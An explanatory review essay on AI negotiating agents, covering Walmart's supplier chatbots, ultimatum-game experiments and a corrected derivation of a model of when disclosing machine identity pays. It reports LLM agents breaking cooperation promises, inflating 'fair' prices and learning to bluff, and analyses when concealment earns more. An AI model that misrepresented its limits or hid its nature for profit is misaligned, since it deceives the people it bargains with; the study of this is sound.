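# Honesty and deception by artificial agents that bargain with people

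## What counts as honesty when a machine bargains with a person?

An AI negotiating agent is a program that exchanges offers with another party and can close a deal for its principal, the person or firm that deploys it. Companies already use such agents to bargain with people, mostly in procurement, where a firm buys goods and services from outside suppliers. Walmart is the best-known case. Walmart has more than 100,000 suppliers, and about 20% of its deals with them were boilerplate, because hiring enough people to negotiate every contract would have cost more than it saved. According to the Harvard Program on Negotiation's *Chatbot Negotiations*, in early 2021 Walmart tested a chatbot from the company Pactum for three months in Canada with 89 suppliers of things like shopping carts.

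The chatbot negotiated for better payment schedules and could offer concessions on Walmart's right to terminate the contract in return. It could also offer a supplier more business in exchange for a lower price. It closed deals with 64% of the suppliers, in 11 days on average, and saved Walmart 1.5%. By late 2022, after the United States, Chile and South Africa were added, it had closed deals with 68% of suppliers and saved 3%.

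The work has since spread well beyond shopping carts. *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* (Revilla and Saenz, 2025) describes how Walmart uses AI to settle replenishment terms for frequently bought, low-margin items without human approval. Procurement Magazine (2026) reported in July that Walmart uses Pactum's agents at scale to negotiate payment terms and price discounts. Pactum (2026) claims more than 50 of the world's largest enterprises as users.

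Walmart's suppliers evidently know that they are negotiating with a machine, since they have told Walmart what they think of it. Engadget's *Walmart's suppliers would rather negotiate with AI than a human* reports that three out of four preferred the chatbot to a human, and a June 2026 interview with Pactum's chief executive in Procurement Magazine (2026) gives a figure of 80%. Both figures come from the buyer's side. The pilot's 83% approval rating covered only suppliers who had closed a deal, and suppliers have reasons to speak well of a large customer's new software.

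This agent discloses that it is a machine, but it doesn't necessarily disclose its goals in the negotiation. Walmart sets the budget and the required terms before the talks begin, and a supplier who learned the budget would presumably ask for all of it. Any negotiator, human or machine, has a limit to protect, which creates most of the incentive to deceive.

### Ten dollars and one offer

Economists study a very simple form of that temptation with the ultimatum game. An experimenter offers ten dollars to two strangers. One of them, the proposer, names a split, such as seven dollars for herself and three for the other person, the responder. If the responder accepts, both take their money. If the responder rejects the split, both get nothing. The game lasts one round, and the responder cannot make a counter-offer.

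*Social preferences across different populations*, an analysis that pools earlier experiments, notes that most responders turn down offers of 20% or less. In the ten-dollar game, that means giving up two dollars to keep a stranger from getting eight. A responder who cared only about money would accept a single cent, and a proposer who knew this would offer only that.

The pattern goes back to the original experiment, which Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze published in 1982 and Falk summarises in *Experimental and behavioral economics*. The stakes were small, 4 or 10 German marks. Proposers offered 37% on average, and 7 of the 21 offered an even split. When the same people played again a week later, the average offer fell to 32% and only two proposers offered half. Responders rejected 5 of the 21 offers. *Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and Kuilen, 2004)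 later pooled 75 results from 37 papers and found an average offer of 40% and a rejection rate of 16%. Responders rejected offers less often when the proposer offered a larger share or when the total sum was larger, so rejection rates from games with small stakes probably overstate how often people would refuse offers when negotiating a serious contract.

A person's acceptance threshold, written *q* in formal work, is the smallest share that person will accept. Someone with *q* = 0.3 accepts three dollars out of ten and refuses $2.99. The 16% rejection rate does not measure this threshold, because most proposers anticipate rejection and offer enough to avoid it. To measure it more directly, experimenters can use the strategy method, in which they ask responders beforehand which offers they would accept. Oosterbeek and colleagues found that responders are less willing to accept when asked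 this way, so even in the laboratory a person's threshold depends somewhat on how experimenters ask about it.

People may refuse free money because they dislike ending up with less than someone else and will give up a little to close the gap, or because they resent unfair treatment and will pay to punish it. The difference matters more than usual when the proposer is a program. A program gains nothing from keeping the eight dollars, so some people may see little point in punishing it. Others may resent a low offer even more when a firm has sent software to make it.

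Only the responder knows the smallest offer they will accept, and guessing too low costs the proposer much more than guessing too high. Suppose the two are splitting ten dollars and the responder will take three. Offering four wastes one dollar, while offering two loses the seven the proposer could have kept. If she knows only that the threshold is either two dollars or four, with equal odds, offering four earns her six for certain. Offering two earns her eight half the time and nothing otherwise, an average of four, so even a wholly selfish proposer should be generous here. If she could read each responder correctly, she would offer each their threshold and keep seven on average. Reading people well is therefore worth a dollar a game to her, and a machine that has bargained with thousands of people might do it better than she can.

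### Floors, ceilings and the even split

The ultimatum game leaves out talk, where most real deception in bargaining takes place, so haggling over a price is a better model. *Used Car Salesbots* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) uses the example of a kilogram of white rice. The seller can get $1.00 for it on the open market and so will not accept less, while the buyer can get the same rice elsewhere for $2.00 and so will not pay more. These are their reservation prices, the worst prices each would accept rather than walk away.

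Any price between them leaves both better off than no deal. The dollar of difference is the surplus, the gain that the trade creates and the two sides divide. At $1.50 each gets fifty cents. This even split is also the answer that the mathematician John Nash's theory of bargaining gives for the case. His solution picks the price *p* that makes the product of the two gains as large as possible:

(2.00 − *p*) × (*p* − 1.00)

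At $1.50 the product of the two parties' gains is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. At $1.80 it is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and at either reservation price it is zero. Nash derived the product from four conditions that a reasonable settlement should meet: neither party could do better without the other doing worse; parties in identical positions get identical gains; the units used to measure gains don't affect the result; and removing options the parties would not have chosen doesn't change it. When each side values every extra cent equally and gets nothing from a failed deal, the solution is the midpoint of the two reservation prices.

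All of this assumes that both sides know both numbers. If each knows only its own, either can shift the midpoint by misstating its limit. If the seller says she cannot go below $1.60 and the buyer believes her, splitting the apparent difference gives $1.80, and the seller gets eighty cents of the surplus instead of fifty. The buyer can do the same by claiming a ceiling of $1.40. If both do it and neither retreats, the stated ranges don't overlap, the talks fail, and the two lose a dollar of surplus they could have shared.

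A reservation price resembles an acceptance threshold, but the rice buyer's ceiling comes from the market. In the ultimatum game, refusing leaves the responder with nothing, so the threshold comes largely from the responder's sense of what is fair. Both the market and fairness influence real bargainers. A shopper may refuse rice at $1.95, five cents under her ceiling, because she thinks the seller is gouging her. An agent that estimates only her market alternatives would wrongly expect her to accept.

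### Honest about what?

Researchers who study bargaining machines often mean different things by "honesty." In *Fairness and Deception in Human Interactions with Artificial Agents* (Cimpeanu and Stewart, 2023), it is the probability that the human knows the other player is a machine. The artificial player in their model makes and answers offers but never makes claims about its own limits, so it cannot lie about them. Miceli-Barone and colleagues instead study how truthfully an agent describes its own reservation price. Their bargainers are language models that bargain with one another, so there is no person to mislead about who is a machine.

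It helps to distinguish concealment from misrepresentation. Concealment means the person does not know the counterpart is a machine; its opposite is disclosure. Misrepresentation means false or misleading statements about the agent's own prices, preferences or intentions.

Misrepresentation comes in degrees, and Miceli-Barone and colleagues grade them on a scale from 0 to 4:

| Score | Conduct | What the rice seller might do |
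|---|---|---|
| 0 | Outright lie | Claim a floor of $1.60 when it is $1.00 |
| 1 | Misleading but technically true | Mention the one shop in town that charges $2.20 |
| 2 | Withholds information without lying | Say nothing about her floor |
| 3 | Transparent while pursuing its own interest | Admit the floor and argue for $1.70 anyway |
| 4 | Fully helpful, even against its own interest | Admit the floor and offer to sell near it |

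(The rice seller's lines are illustrations, not taken from their transcripts.) The neutral point is 2, which seems right for bargaining. Hardly anyone expects the other side to volunteer its limit, and a buyer who hears nothing about the seller's floor has not come to believe anything false. Silence becomes deception when one side can see that the other holds a false belief and profits from leaving it uncorrected.

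The lower grades are harder to tell apart in practice than in theory. In one transcript, a seller who would accept as little as $1.29 asked for $1.95 and called it a "fair price". Fairness is a matter of opinion, so a strict reader could not call this a lie. But the buyer, who did not know the seller's minimum, had good reason to take it as information about what the goods were worth.

Concealment also has degrees. A chatbot can claim to be a woman in the purchasing department, sign with a human name and let the supplier draw the conclusion, or say nothing about what it is. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) used the third approach in one version of its experiment, with the partner's nature "withheld but not falsified". Cimpeanu and Stewart's measure does not distinguish between these approaches, since it depends only on whether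 the person knows they are dealing with a machine. The difference could matter a good deal to a regulator, or to a supplier who finds out afterwards.

In the main version of the same experiment, Wang and colleagues show how an agent can be honest about being a machine but deceptive about what it will do. They had people play a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players do best jointly if both cooperate but each gains individually by defecting. Players could exchange messages before choosing, and the experimenters told everyone from the start whether their partner was a human or a machine. The agents promised to cooperate, but those instructed to be selfish often broke their word, those instructed to be fair occasionally did, and those instructed to be cooperative kept it. It would be just as easy to build an agent that passes itself off as a person but truthfully states the lowest price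 it would accept and keeps every promise. Revilla and Saenz advise telling suppliers that they are talking to a machine, but this doesn't ensure that the machine will be honest about its terms or keep its promises.

### Deceiving without settled intentions

In everyday speech, deception requires intent, so someone who passes on an out-of-date price list in good faith has made a mistake rather than deceived anyone. Applying that test to a machine is difficult because researchers disagree about whether programs have intentions, a dispute that Sarkadi, Mei and Awad (2023) review in *Should My Agent Lie for Me*. Some researchers hold that deception by present-day AI has more to do with human perception than with any purpose in the machine. One of their terms for this is "banal" deception, in which people mislead themselves when given the right setting and technology. Sarkadi and colleagues argue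 that some artificial agents can also deceive deliberately, by modelling what the target believes and choosing messages to change it. Miceli-Barone and colleagues are more reserved and ask readers to take words such as "lying" as metaphors.

A supplier who gives up 3% because she believes in a rival bid that does not exist loses that money whatever went on inside the software. Sarkadi and colleagues start from the common definition of deception as a process by which one entity causes another to hold a false belief. For bargaining, it is worth adding that the false belief must benefit the agent or its principal. This definition covers a case from their survey, a marketing machine that never states a falsehood yet produces misleading and very profitable advertisements. It also covers a chatbot that signs its emails with a human name, if the supplier would have bargained harder with software.

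The condition about benefit is meant to distinguish deception from error, but it can do so only over many cases. A chatbot that misquotes prices at random will sometimes give a supplier a false belief that profits the chatbot's owner, and nobody could tell from that one conversation whether it was deception or error. Over a thousand conversations, random errors should hurt the owner about as often as they help. If the misquotes nearly always help, error becomes a less plausible explanation.

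The definition doesn't settle who is to blame. A firm may instruct its agent to invent a rival bid, or the agent may learn to bluff without being told to, as chatbots did in a Facebook study mentioned by the Program on Negotiation. The supplier suffers the same loss either way, but in the second case the firm may not know what claims its agent is making. An agent can also deceive its own principal, for instance about how hard it tried, but that deception doesn't involve the supplier.

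Concealment can only benefit the agent if people treat a known machine differently from a person. Many experiments have found that they do, and Wang and colleagues call the lower cooperation that machines receive the "machine penalty". Hiding the machine should help where this penalty holds, but it would lose an advantage where people prefer the machine, as Walmart's suppliers reportedly do. Disclosure may also change how accurately the agent can judge a person's threshold. Cimpeanu and Stewart combine these effects in a model to work out when the honest agent earns more.

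Whether an agent gains by misrepresenting the lowest offer it will accept depends on whether the other side believes it, how often the bluff prevents a deal that honesty would have closed, and what happens if the bluff is discovered. The question is complicated by the law, which often tolerates bluffing about one's limits. The gain is measured by the agent's average earnings, with every failed deal counted as zero.

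## When does an agent earn more by saying it is a machine?

Cimpeanu and Stewart express the effects of disclosure in the ultimatum game as a single payoff formula that is simple enough to solve by hand. They posted the work as a preprint in December 2023, and the University of St Andrews still listed it as a working paper in April 2026. The preprint's conditions for honesty contain a sign error, and no journal version that could correct it seems to have appeared. The derivation here therefore starts from the payoff formula instead of those conditions.

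### What the agent earns

The agent and the person play two games, one in each role, and the agent's payoff is its total from both. The pie in each game is worth 1 in the formulas and ten dollars in the examples.

In one game the person proposes and offers the agent a share *p*. The agent accepts with probability

f(p) = 1 / (1 + exp[θ(p_c − p)])

This is an S-shaped curve. The constant p_c is the offer that the agent accepts half the time, and θ sets how steeply acceptance rises around that point. Cimpeanu and Stewart use p_c = 0.25 and θ = 10, so the agent accepts $1 out of $10 about 18% of the time, $2.50 half the time, $4 about 82% of the time and $5 about 92% of the time. Its average earnings in this role are p·f(p), which comes to $3.27 when the person offers $4.

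In the other game, the agent proposes, offering its estimate of the person's acceptance threshold *q*. If the estimate is too low, the person refuses and the agent gets nothing; otherwise the formula counts the agent's payoff as 1 − q. The inference accuracy α is the probability that the agent does not underestimate, so it earns α(1 − q) on average. An agent with α = 0.8 earns an average of $4.80 a game from someone whose threshold is $4.

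Disclosure changes three of these quantities. The person's offer becomes p(1 + c_p), so a c_p of −0.15 turns $4 into $3.40. The person's threshold becomes q(1 + c_q), so a positive c_q means that the person demands more. Disclosure also removes a share ε of the agent's underestimates, reducing their probability from 1 − α to (1 − ε)(1 − α). The agent's accuracy therefore rises from α to α + ε(1 − α), for instance from 0.50 to 0.55 when α = 0.5 and ε = 0.1. Cimpeanu and Stewart suggest that an honest agent could gain accuracy by getting better information about what the person wants, but they assume this gain in their model and do not estimate its size.

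A responder's threshold might move because she cares more or less about punishing unfairness when the proposer is a machine. CORE Econ's *The ultimatum game*, a textbook chapter, describes a responder who thinks an even split of $100 is fair. She weighs the money on offer, y, against the satisfaction of punishing a stingy proposer, R(50 − y), where R measures how much she cares about punishing unfairness. She refuses any offer below 50R/(1 + R), so if R is 4, her threshold is $40. She may mind a low offer less when a program makes it. If R fell to 1.5, for example, her threshold would drop to $30 (c_q = −0.25). Raising her threshold to just $44 (c_q = 0.10) would take a larger change in R, from 4 to above 7, because her threshold is already close to $50 and cannot exceed that in this model.

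The reasons for a change in offers are more mixed, since people make generous offers partly out of caution. Qi, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Stochasticity of Ultimatum Games*, had people make offers to a computer and told some of them exactly how likely it was to accept each amount. Even those people offered substantially more than would have earned them the most. Seriously risk-averse people offered more than others, as did people who did badly on a separate test of handling probabilities. Someone who offers $4 for fear of a refusal has much the same reason to offer $4 to a machine, so c_p could be small even for someone who feels no generosity towards software.

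Put together, with β for the honesty rate, the probability that the person knows the agent is a machine, the agent's payoff is

(1 − β)[p·f(p) + α(1 − q)] + β[p(1 + c_p)·f(p(1 + c_p)) + (α + ε(1 − α))(1 − q(1 + c_q))]

The first square bracket holds the earnings of a hidden agent, and the second holds those of a known one.

### Full disclosure or none

The payoff is a weighted average of the two brackets, so it cannot exceed the larger one. The agent therefore does best at β = 1 or β = 0. A firm that disclosed to a random half of its suppliers would earn more by either always disclosing or never disclosing, whichever pays better. If the brackets are equal, disclosure doesn't affect the payoff.

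This holds for one agent facing one person. A firm that could predict which suppliers react badly to machines would gain by telling only the others that its agent is a machine, a less comfortable result than a single policy for everyone.

The same reasoning applies when some people guess that the agent is a machine. If one person in five guesses, concealment has four-fifths of its full advantage or disadvantage, so the better policy stays the same. This assumes that people who guess react exactly like people the firm has told, but a supplier who feels tricked may react differently.

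What remains is to find which bracket is larger. Write ΔP for the change in what the agent earns from the person's offers:

ΔP = p(1 + c_p)·f(p(1 + c_p)) − p·f(p)

The change in what it earns from its own proposals is

(α + ε(1 − α))(1 − q(1 + c_q)) − α(1 − q)

Adding the two and collecting the terms that contain α gives the gain from disclosure:

D(α) = ΔP + ε(1 − q(1 + c_q)) − α[ε(1 − q) + (1 − ε)q·c_q]

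The agent should disclose when D is positive. D is a straight line in α, so its values at the two ends are enough to find its sign everywhere. At α = 0 a hidden agent's proposals all fail, and

D(0) = ΔP + ε(1 − q(1 + c_q))

At α = 1 the agent never underestimates anyone, disclosure has no errors to remove, and most of the formula cancels:

D(1) = ΔP − q·c_q

If both ends are positive, disclosure pays at every level of accuracy. If both are negative, it never pays. If they have opposite signs, the line crosses zero somewhere between, at the accuracy cut-off

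α* = D(0) / (D(0) − D(1))

Here are the four possibilities with p = q = 0.4, ε = 0.1 and the acceptance curve given above.

| How the person reacts to a known machine | D(0) | D(1) | More profitable policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same offers, demands 10% less | +0.064 | +0.040 | Always disclose |
| Offers 15% less, demands 10% more | −0.029 | −0.125 | Never disclose |
| Same offers, demands 10% more | +0.056 | −0.040 | Disclose only if α is below 0.58 |
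| Offers 15% less, demands 25% less | −0.015 | +0.015 | Disclose only if α is above 0.51 |

The two reactions with a cut-off need working through, because they point in opposite directions as agents improve.

### Ana and Ben

Ana makes a machine the same offers she would make a person, but she wants at least $4.40 from it, where she would take $4 from a person. If an agent reads her with accuracy α = 0.5 and hides that it is a machine, it closes half its proposals and keeps $6 each time, for an average of $3.00. If it discloses, it closes 55% of them and keeps $5.60, for an average of $3.08. An agent with α = 0.9 averages $5.40 if it hides what it is. Disclosure raises its accuracy only to 0.91 and gives Ana an extra 40 cents on every deal, so its average falls to about $5.10. An agent earns more by disclosing only if its α is below 0.056/0.096, or about 0.58.

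Ben offers a known machine $3.40 where he would have offered a person $4, but he also accepts $3 from it where he would have held out for $4 from a person. His lower offers cost the agent 85 cents on average, more than the 60 cents he takes off, because the agent refuses 29% of offers at $3.40 and only 18% at $4. Saying it is a machine therefore earns the agent more only if it gains over 85 cents when it proposes. With α = 0.3, its earnings as proposer rise from $1.80 to $2.59, a gain of 79 cents, which isn't quite enough. With α = 0.9, they rise from $5.40 to $6.37, a gain of 97 cents, which is enough. The break-even value of α is about 0.51.

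The accuracy gain from disclosure shrinks as α rises, because an agent that seldom underestimates people has few mistakes to avoid. The effect of a changed threshold grows with α, because it changes the agent's earnings only when the person accepts, and a more accurate agent gets more acceptances. The agent earns forty cents less each time Ana accepts if she knows it is a machine, so it gains more by hiding as it gets better at reading her. With Ben, it earns an extra dollar per acceptance if he knows, so disclosure becomes more attractive as the agent's accuracy improves.

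Ana's pattern is much easier to produce than Ben's. If offers stay the same, any rise in the threshold creates a cut-off, which drops quickly from 0.94 for a 1% rise to 0.74 for 5% and 0.33 for 25%. To get Ben's pattern with these parameters, the threshold has to fall by more than a sixth, and offers have to fall by an amount within a narrow band. If Ben accepts 25% less, for example, he must cut his offers by between roughly 12% and 18%. With a smaller cut the agent should always disclose to him, and with a larger one it never should. The model therefore gives some support to the warning that more capable agents will have more reason to hide that they are machines, but this depends on people demanding more from machines, which has to be tested by experiment.

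Ana's cut-off also depends heavily on ε, the number in the model with the least evidence behind it. Her cut-off is 0.58 if disclosure removes 10% of the agent's underestimates, but 0.41 if it removes 5% and 0.81 if it removes 30%.

Cimpeanu and Stewart describe p = q = 0.4 as a high level of fairness. It matches the average offer that Oosterbeek and colleagues found, but it is high for a threshold, because plenty of people accept 30%. Competition between responders probably lowers thresholds further, and suppliers usually have competitors. CORE Econ's *Fair farmers, self-interested students?* describes an experiment in which the average accepted offer was 43% of the pie with one responder and 26% when two competed for it. With a threshold of 0.25, Ana's cut-off rises to 0.74, because 10% of a smaller threshold is less money. Ben moves into the group to whom the agent should never disclose,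 because a quarter off a $2.50 threshold saves the agent at most 62 cents a deal, which no longer covers what it loses on his offers.

The sums at stake near a cut-off are small. With Ben and an accuracy of 0.9, disclosure earns the agent twelve cents more over two ten-dollar games than the $8.67 it would otherwise have made. If concealment gave an agent an advantage of that size, even a modest chance of a fine or an angry customer, neither of which the formula includes, would cancel it.

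### The slipped sign

The preprint's own conditions for honesty give different answers from these figures because the sign of c_q changes during the derivation. In the payoff formula, a known machine faces a threshold of q(1 + c_q), so a positive c_q raises the threshold and hurts the agent. When Cimpeanu and Stewart take the derivative with respect to β, the term becomes q(1 − c_q), so a positive c_q lowers the threshold. Their final expression for the cut-off uses both signs, with 1 + c_q in the numerator and a denominator that follows only from 1 − c_q.

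Their map of the four regimes fits the discount reading. They describe positive values of both c_p and c_q as "unambiguously positive responses" to machines and mark that whole region as one where honesty is always profitable. This is right for c_p, but for c_q it contradicts the payoff formula, under which honesty toward Ana, whose c_q is positive, is unprofitable for any agent that reads her well.

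The mistake changes results. With Ana's numbers, the printed condition implies that disclosure earns more whenever α is below 2.33, which is always true because α is a probability. With Ben's numbers, the condition gives a wrong answer whether his c_q is negative or positive. His original value of −0.25 again gives "always disclose", while +0.25, which follows the convention of the map, gives a minimum accuracy of 1.18, which means "never disclose".

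The qualitative finding still holds, since there are four regimes because the gain from disclosure is linear in α, which is true under either sign. A reader can correct most of the map by reversing the c_q axis. The map's boundaries are probably also slightly off, since Cimpeanu and Stewart report drawing it from the printed conditions, unless their code was right where the text was wrong.

### Can an agent be accurate by overpaying?

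The payoff formula has a more serious problem. It credits the agent with 1 − q whenever the agent does not underestimate the person, however far the estimate overshoots. An agent that offers everyone the whole ten dollars never underestimates anybody, so its α is 1, and the formula credits it with $6 from Ana when it actually earns nothing. A more sensible agent that always offers half also has an α of 1 with Ana and with Ben, though it knows nothing about either of them, and it earns $5 where the formula gives $6.

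In *Modeling Human Decision Making in Cliff-Edge environments*, Katz and Kraus (2006) let the proposer keep only what is left after the actual offer. They compare making an offer to walking towards the edge of a cliff for the view, which improves with each step until the walker falls. Similarly, a lower offer leaves the proposer more money unless the responder rejects it. Offering more than the responder would have accepted avoids rejection but gives away money, and Cimpeanu and Stewart's formula leaves out that loss.

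Rejections can greatly reduce what a proposer earns from a low offer. CORE Econ works through results that Joseph Henrich and colleagues collected from farmers in Kenya and students in the United States. All the farmers accepted half the pie, so a proposer who offered half earned 50%. An offer of 40% had a 96% chance of acceptance and earned the proposer 58% on average, while an offer of 30% had a 52% chance and earned only 36%. The students accepted low offers more readily. Only 15% of them rejected an offer of 30%, so it earned the proposer 59.5% on average, more than any other offer in the experiment.

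A proposer who had to make every student the same offer would therefore do best with an accuracy of 0.85. Raising the offer to half would raise α to 1 but lose the proposer nearly ten percentage points of the pie. So α is an imperfect measure of how well an agent reads people, because a cautious agent that overpays everyone scores higher than a shrewd one that accepts some refusals. However, CORE Econ notes that responders in Papua New Guinea commonly rejected offers of more than half, either because they disliked the inequality even when it favoured them or because they did not want the social debt that comes with a large gift.

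Whether this upsets the conclusions about honesty depends on how disclosure affects overpayment. Suppose the agent pays Ana an average of a dollar more than necessary whenever it doesn't underestimate her. If disclosure doesn't change that overpayment, her cut-off moves only from 0.58 to 0.53. But disclosure is supposed to bring better information, which should reduce overpayment as well as underestimates. If the overpayment falls to fifty cents, an agent known to be a machine saves fifty cents on each deal and loses forty cents because Ana demands more. The agent then earns more by disclosing at every level of accuracy, so there is no longer a cut-off.

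This weakens the argument that skilled agents have nothing to learn from being honest. That argument holds for an agent that offers the least each person will accept, but not for one that avoids refusals by paying everybody generously. A firm might plausibly run an agent this way when a failed deal is expensive. *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* (Song, Cimpeanu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by assuming that AI proposers know in advance what each person will accept, so they make no offers that are too low or too generous for disclosure to correct.

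### An agent that turns money down

The acceptance curve f is a strange choice for an agent meant to earn as much as possible. Such an agent would accept any positive offer, but Cimpeanu and Stewart's agent refuses almost a fifth of offers of 40%.

The agent refuses low offers because it was designed to nudge people towards fairness. If an agent accepts everything, a selfish person does best by offering almost nothing. If it follows the curve f, the same person does best by offering about 41%. Refusing low offers can therefore earn the agent more in the long run if people learn from it. But the calculation about honesty holds people's offers fixed at p when the agent is hidden and at p(1 + c_p) when it isn't, so the agent loses the money it refuses and never gets higher offers in return.

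If f = 1, the agent accepts every offer and ΔP becomes p·c_p. Ben's lower offers then cost the agent 60 cents instead of 85. D(0) is +0.01 and D(1) is +0.04, so the agent should always disclose to him. The cut-off at 0.51 came entirely from the agent refusing offers, which made Ben's lower offers look more expensive than they were. Nothing changes for Ana, whose offers are the same either way.

A procurement agent would probably take any price better than its reservation price, so f = 1 seems the better approximation for commercial bargaining. For a perfectly accurate agent, D(1) then becomes p·c_p − q·c_q, so when p and q are equal, the agent earns more by disclosing if c_p is greater than c_q. For example, disclosure raises its earnings if the person offers a machine 15% less but accepts 25% less from it, and lowers them if those percentages are reversed.

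The formula also gives equal weight to the two roles, but few real agents split their time so evenly. An agent that sells at posted prices nearly always proposes. One that invites bids and picks among them mostly responds, and for a pure responder the gain from disclosure is just ΔP, whatever its accuracy. Ben's cut-off is fragile here too, because with the original curve f it exists only if the agent proposes in roughly 46% to 55% of its games. An agent that proposes less often than that should never disclose to him, and one that proposes more often always should. Ana's cut-off is the same for any mix of roles, as long as the agent sometimes proposes.

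### Does honesty need an accuracy gain?

Cimpeanu and Stewart find honesty preferable in a wide range of cases, provided people don't change their behaviour too drastically, but they add that this holds only if honesty makes the agent's estimates more accurate. Setting ε to zero tests the claim:

D(α) = ΔP − α·q·c_q

If the person's offers stay the same and the threshold falls, this is positive for any α above zero. For example, a person might keep offering $4 to a known machine but, like Ben, accept $3 from it. An agent with α = 0.8 then earns $4.80 from its own proposals if it hides that it is a machine and $5.60 if it says so. It earns eighty cents more a game without being any more accurate. A rise in the person's offers can have the same effect. Reading the slipped sign under the opposite convention doesn't make the claim true either, because the same counterexample holds with a positive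 c_q.

The claim is correct only in some circumstances. If people treat machines exactly as they treat each other, then D(α) = ε(1 − q)(1 − α), and the agent can earn more by saying it is a machine only because of the accuracy gain. The claim also holds when people offer machines less and demand more from them, since the accuracy gain then has to make up for both losses. If people are easier on a machine than on a person, the agent can earn more by saying it is a machine even without the accuracy gain.

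The accuracy gain and the change in threshold are harder to separate than they look in the formula, because ε compares the agent's underestimates of the old threshold with its underestimates of the new one. Suppose the agent's estimates for Ana are spread evenly between $2 and $6. Her threshold is $4, so half of them are too low. When she learns that the agent is a machine, her threshold rises to $4.40. If the agent doesn't change how it estimates, 60% of its estimates are now too low. ε is then −0.2 instead of the +0.1 assumed in the worked example, and disclosure costs the agent 76 cents at a level of accuracy where it previously earned eight cents. To reach +0.1, the agent has to notice that Ana now wants more, raise its estimates to match, and then estimate her threshold more accurately than it did before.

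When the threshold falls, the same failure to adjust estimates makes the agent look more skilled. If a person's threshold drops from $4 to $3 and the agent keeps its old estimates, only a quarter of them are too low, so ε is 0.5. The agent has learned nothing and overpays more often, but the formula doesn't penalize overpaying. An agent that expects the drop and cuts every estimate by a quarter has an ε of zero, yet it collects the extra money from the lower threshold. In that case an honest agent can profit without any accuracy gain as the model defines it, though it still has to know how people treat machines.

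Cimpeanu and Stewart's other model provides less support for honesty. It uses the donation game, in which each player can pay a cost to give the other a larger benefit, and the two play indefinitely. The person stays in only if she gets at least a share q of what the pair earn together, while the agent wants at least half. Cimpeanu and Stewart ask how likely a randomly chosen strategy is to meet both requirements, counting only strategies that depend solely on the previous round. With q = 0.4 and a benefit one and a half times the cost, about 0.01% of strategies qualify. Disclosure generally makes them rarer, unless people become more accepting of an unequal split or their cooperation produces more. This measures how hard it is to find a workable strategy and does not directly measure earnings. But the agent already knows the person's threshold perfectly, as it does at α = 1 in the ultimatum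 game, so in both cases disclosure can help only by improving how people treat it.

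## Do people offer less to a known machine, or demand more from it?

Cimpeanu and Stewart's payoff formula includes two values that experimenters have to measure, which are the changes in people's offers (c_p) and acceptance thresholds (c_q) when they know they face a machine. An agent does best if people offer it more and accept lower offers from it.

Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2026), in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of psychological and behavioural responses*, collected 162 studies that compared people's dealings with a machine with matching dealings between people, and pooled 468 effects from 146 of them. People behaved less prosocially towards machines, were less morally engaged with them, and saw them as less responsible, competent and likeable. But an average over so many situations can't be used for either number in the formula, since someone who offers a machine less might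 demand either more or less from it.

### What people offer a machine

Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, measured both how much people offered and the least they would accept. They had 2,905 people in the United Kingdom play five short games, including an ultimatum game over ten units of experimental money. In some cases, ChatGPT made the decisions for the other participant, who still received the earnings. Proposers who knew whether a person or ChatGPT was deciding offered an average of 4.81 units to a person and 4.53 to ChatGPT, or 6% less.

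Each of those proposers named two amounts, one for a person and one for ChatGPT. Differences between proposers therefore don't affect the comparison, but naming both amounts encourages them to draw a distinction they might not have made if they had met only the chatbot.

de Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2018), in *Social decisions and fairness change when people's interests are represented by autonomous agents*, avoided this problem by describing only one kind of partner to each proposer. Their 197 American participants divided 20 tickets for a $30 lottery. The experimenters told some of them that the partner was another participant and the rest that it was a computer agent deciding on a participant's behalf, but in fact the same script answered everyone. Proposers offered 7.27 tickets on average to a supposed participant and 6.34 to a supposed agent, 13% less. The averages combine the ultimatum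 game with the impunity game, in which a responder who refuses gets nothing but the proposer keeps her own share anyway. Across both kinds of partner, offers averaged 8.27 tickets in the ultimatum game and 5.34 in the impunity game, so about two-thirds of the usual offer survives when a refusal can't hurt the proposer.

*Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026) uses a longer game that is closer to real haggling. Two players divide 100 points. If the second player refuses the first player's offer, she makes a counter-offer, and if he refuses that, he makes a final offer. Each round of delay cuts the value of a point to 60% for the first player and to 40% for the second.

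If both cared only about money, he would open by offering her 16 points. He could demand everything at the last stage, which after two delays would be worth 36 points to him. To prevent that, she would have to offer him 60 at the second stage, and the 40 she kept would be worth 16 to her after one delay.

Fu and colleagues ran the game in Osaka in March 2026 with 78 students. A third played each other, and the rest played GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model. First players offered a person 41.7 points on average, but offered the machine 38.2, or 8% less, when its points went to nobody. Of the 130 opening offers in each of these versions, 27 were even splits when the opponent was a person and only 9 when it was the machine. Hardly anyone offered as little as 16 points, so even people who felt nothing for GPT-5.4 were far from treating it only as a source of money.

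Ozkes, Hanaki and colleagues, in *Ultimatum Bargaining* (2024), found less of a difference. They told some participants that their algorithmic opponent imitated people and others that it maximised its gains, and gave the rest no explanation. People generally played against all of these algorithms much as they played against people.

*The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026) reports the largest cut in offers. The study analysed 2,234 participants in the United States who bargained in groups of three over 12 points. Each player's screen labelled the other two as Human or AI, but all the players were people, and none knew which label the others saw. The experiment therefore separates the effect of the label from anything an AI might do differently when bargaining.

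Each cell of an on-screen grid represented one way to divide the points. Any two players could close a deal by staying on the same cell for ten seconds, with or without the third, and anyone outside the deal got nothing. A point was worth 25.5 pence at the start of a round, and its value fell steadily to nothing over two minutes. Groups kept the same members and labels for ten rounds, and the experimenters picked one round at random to pay out.

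Players labelled Human who faced one opponent labelled Human and one labelled AI first offered 3.33 points to the Human and 2.39 to the AI, or 28% less. Players labelled AI, who did not know they had that label, made a similar distinction, offering 3.23 points to the Human and 2.58 to the AI.

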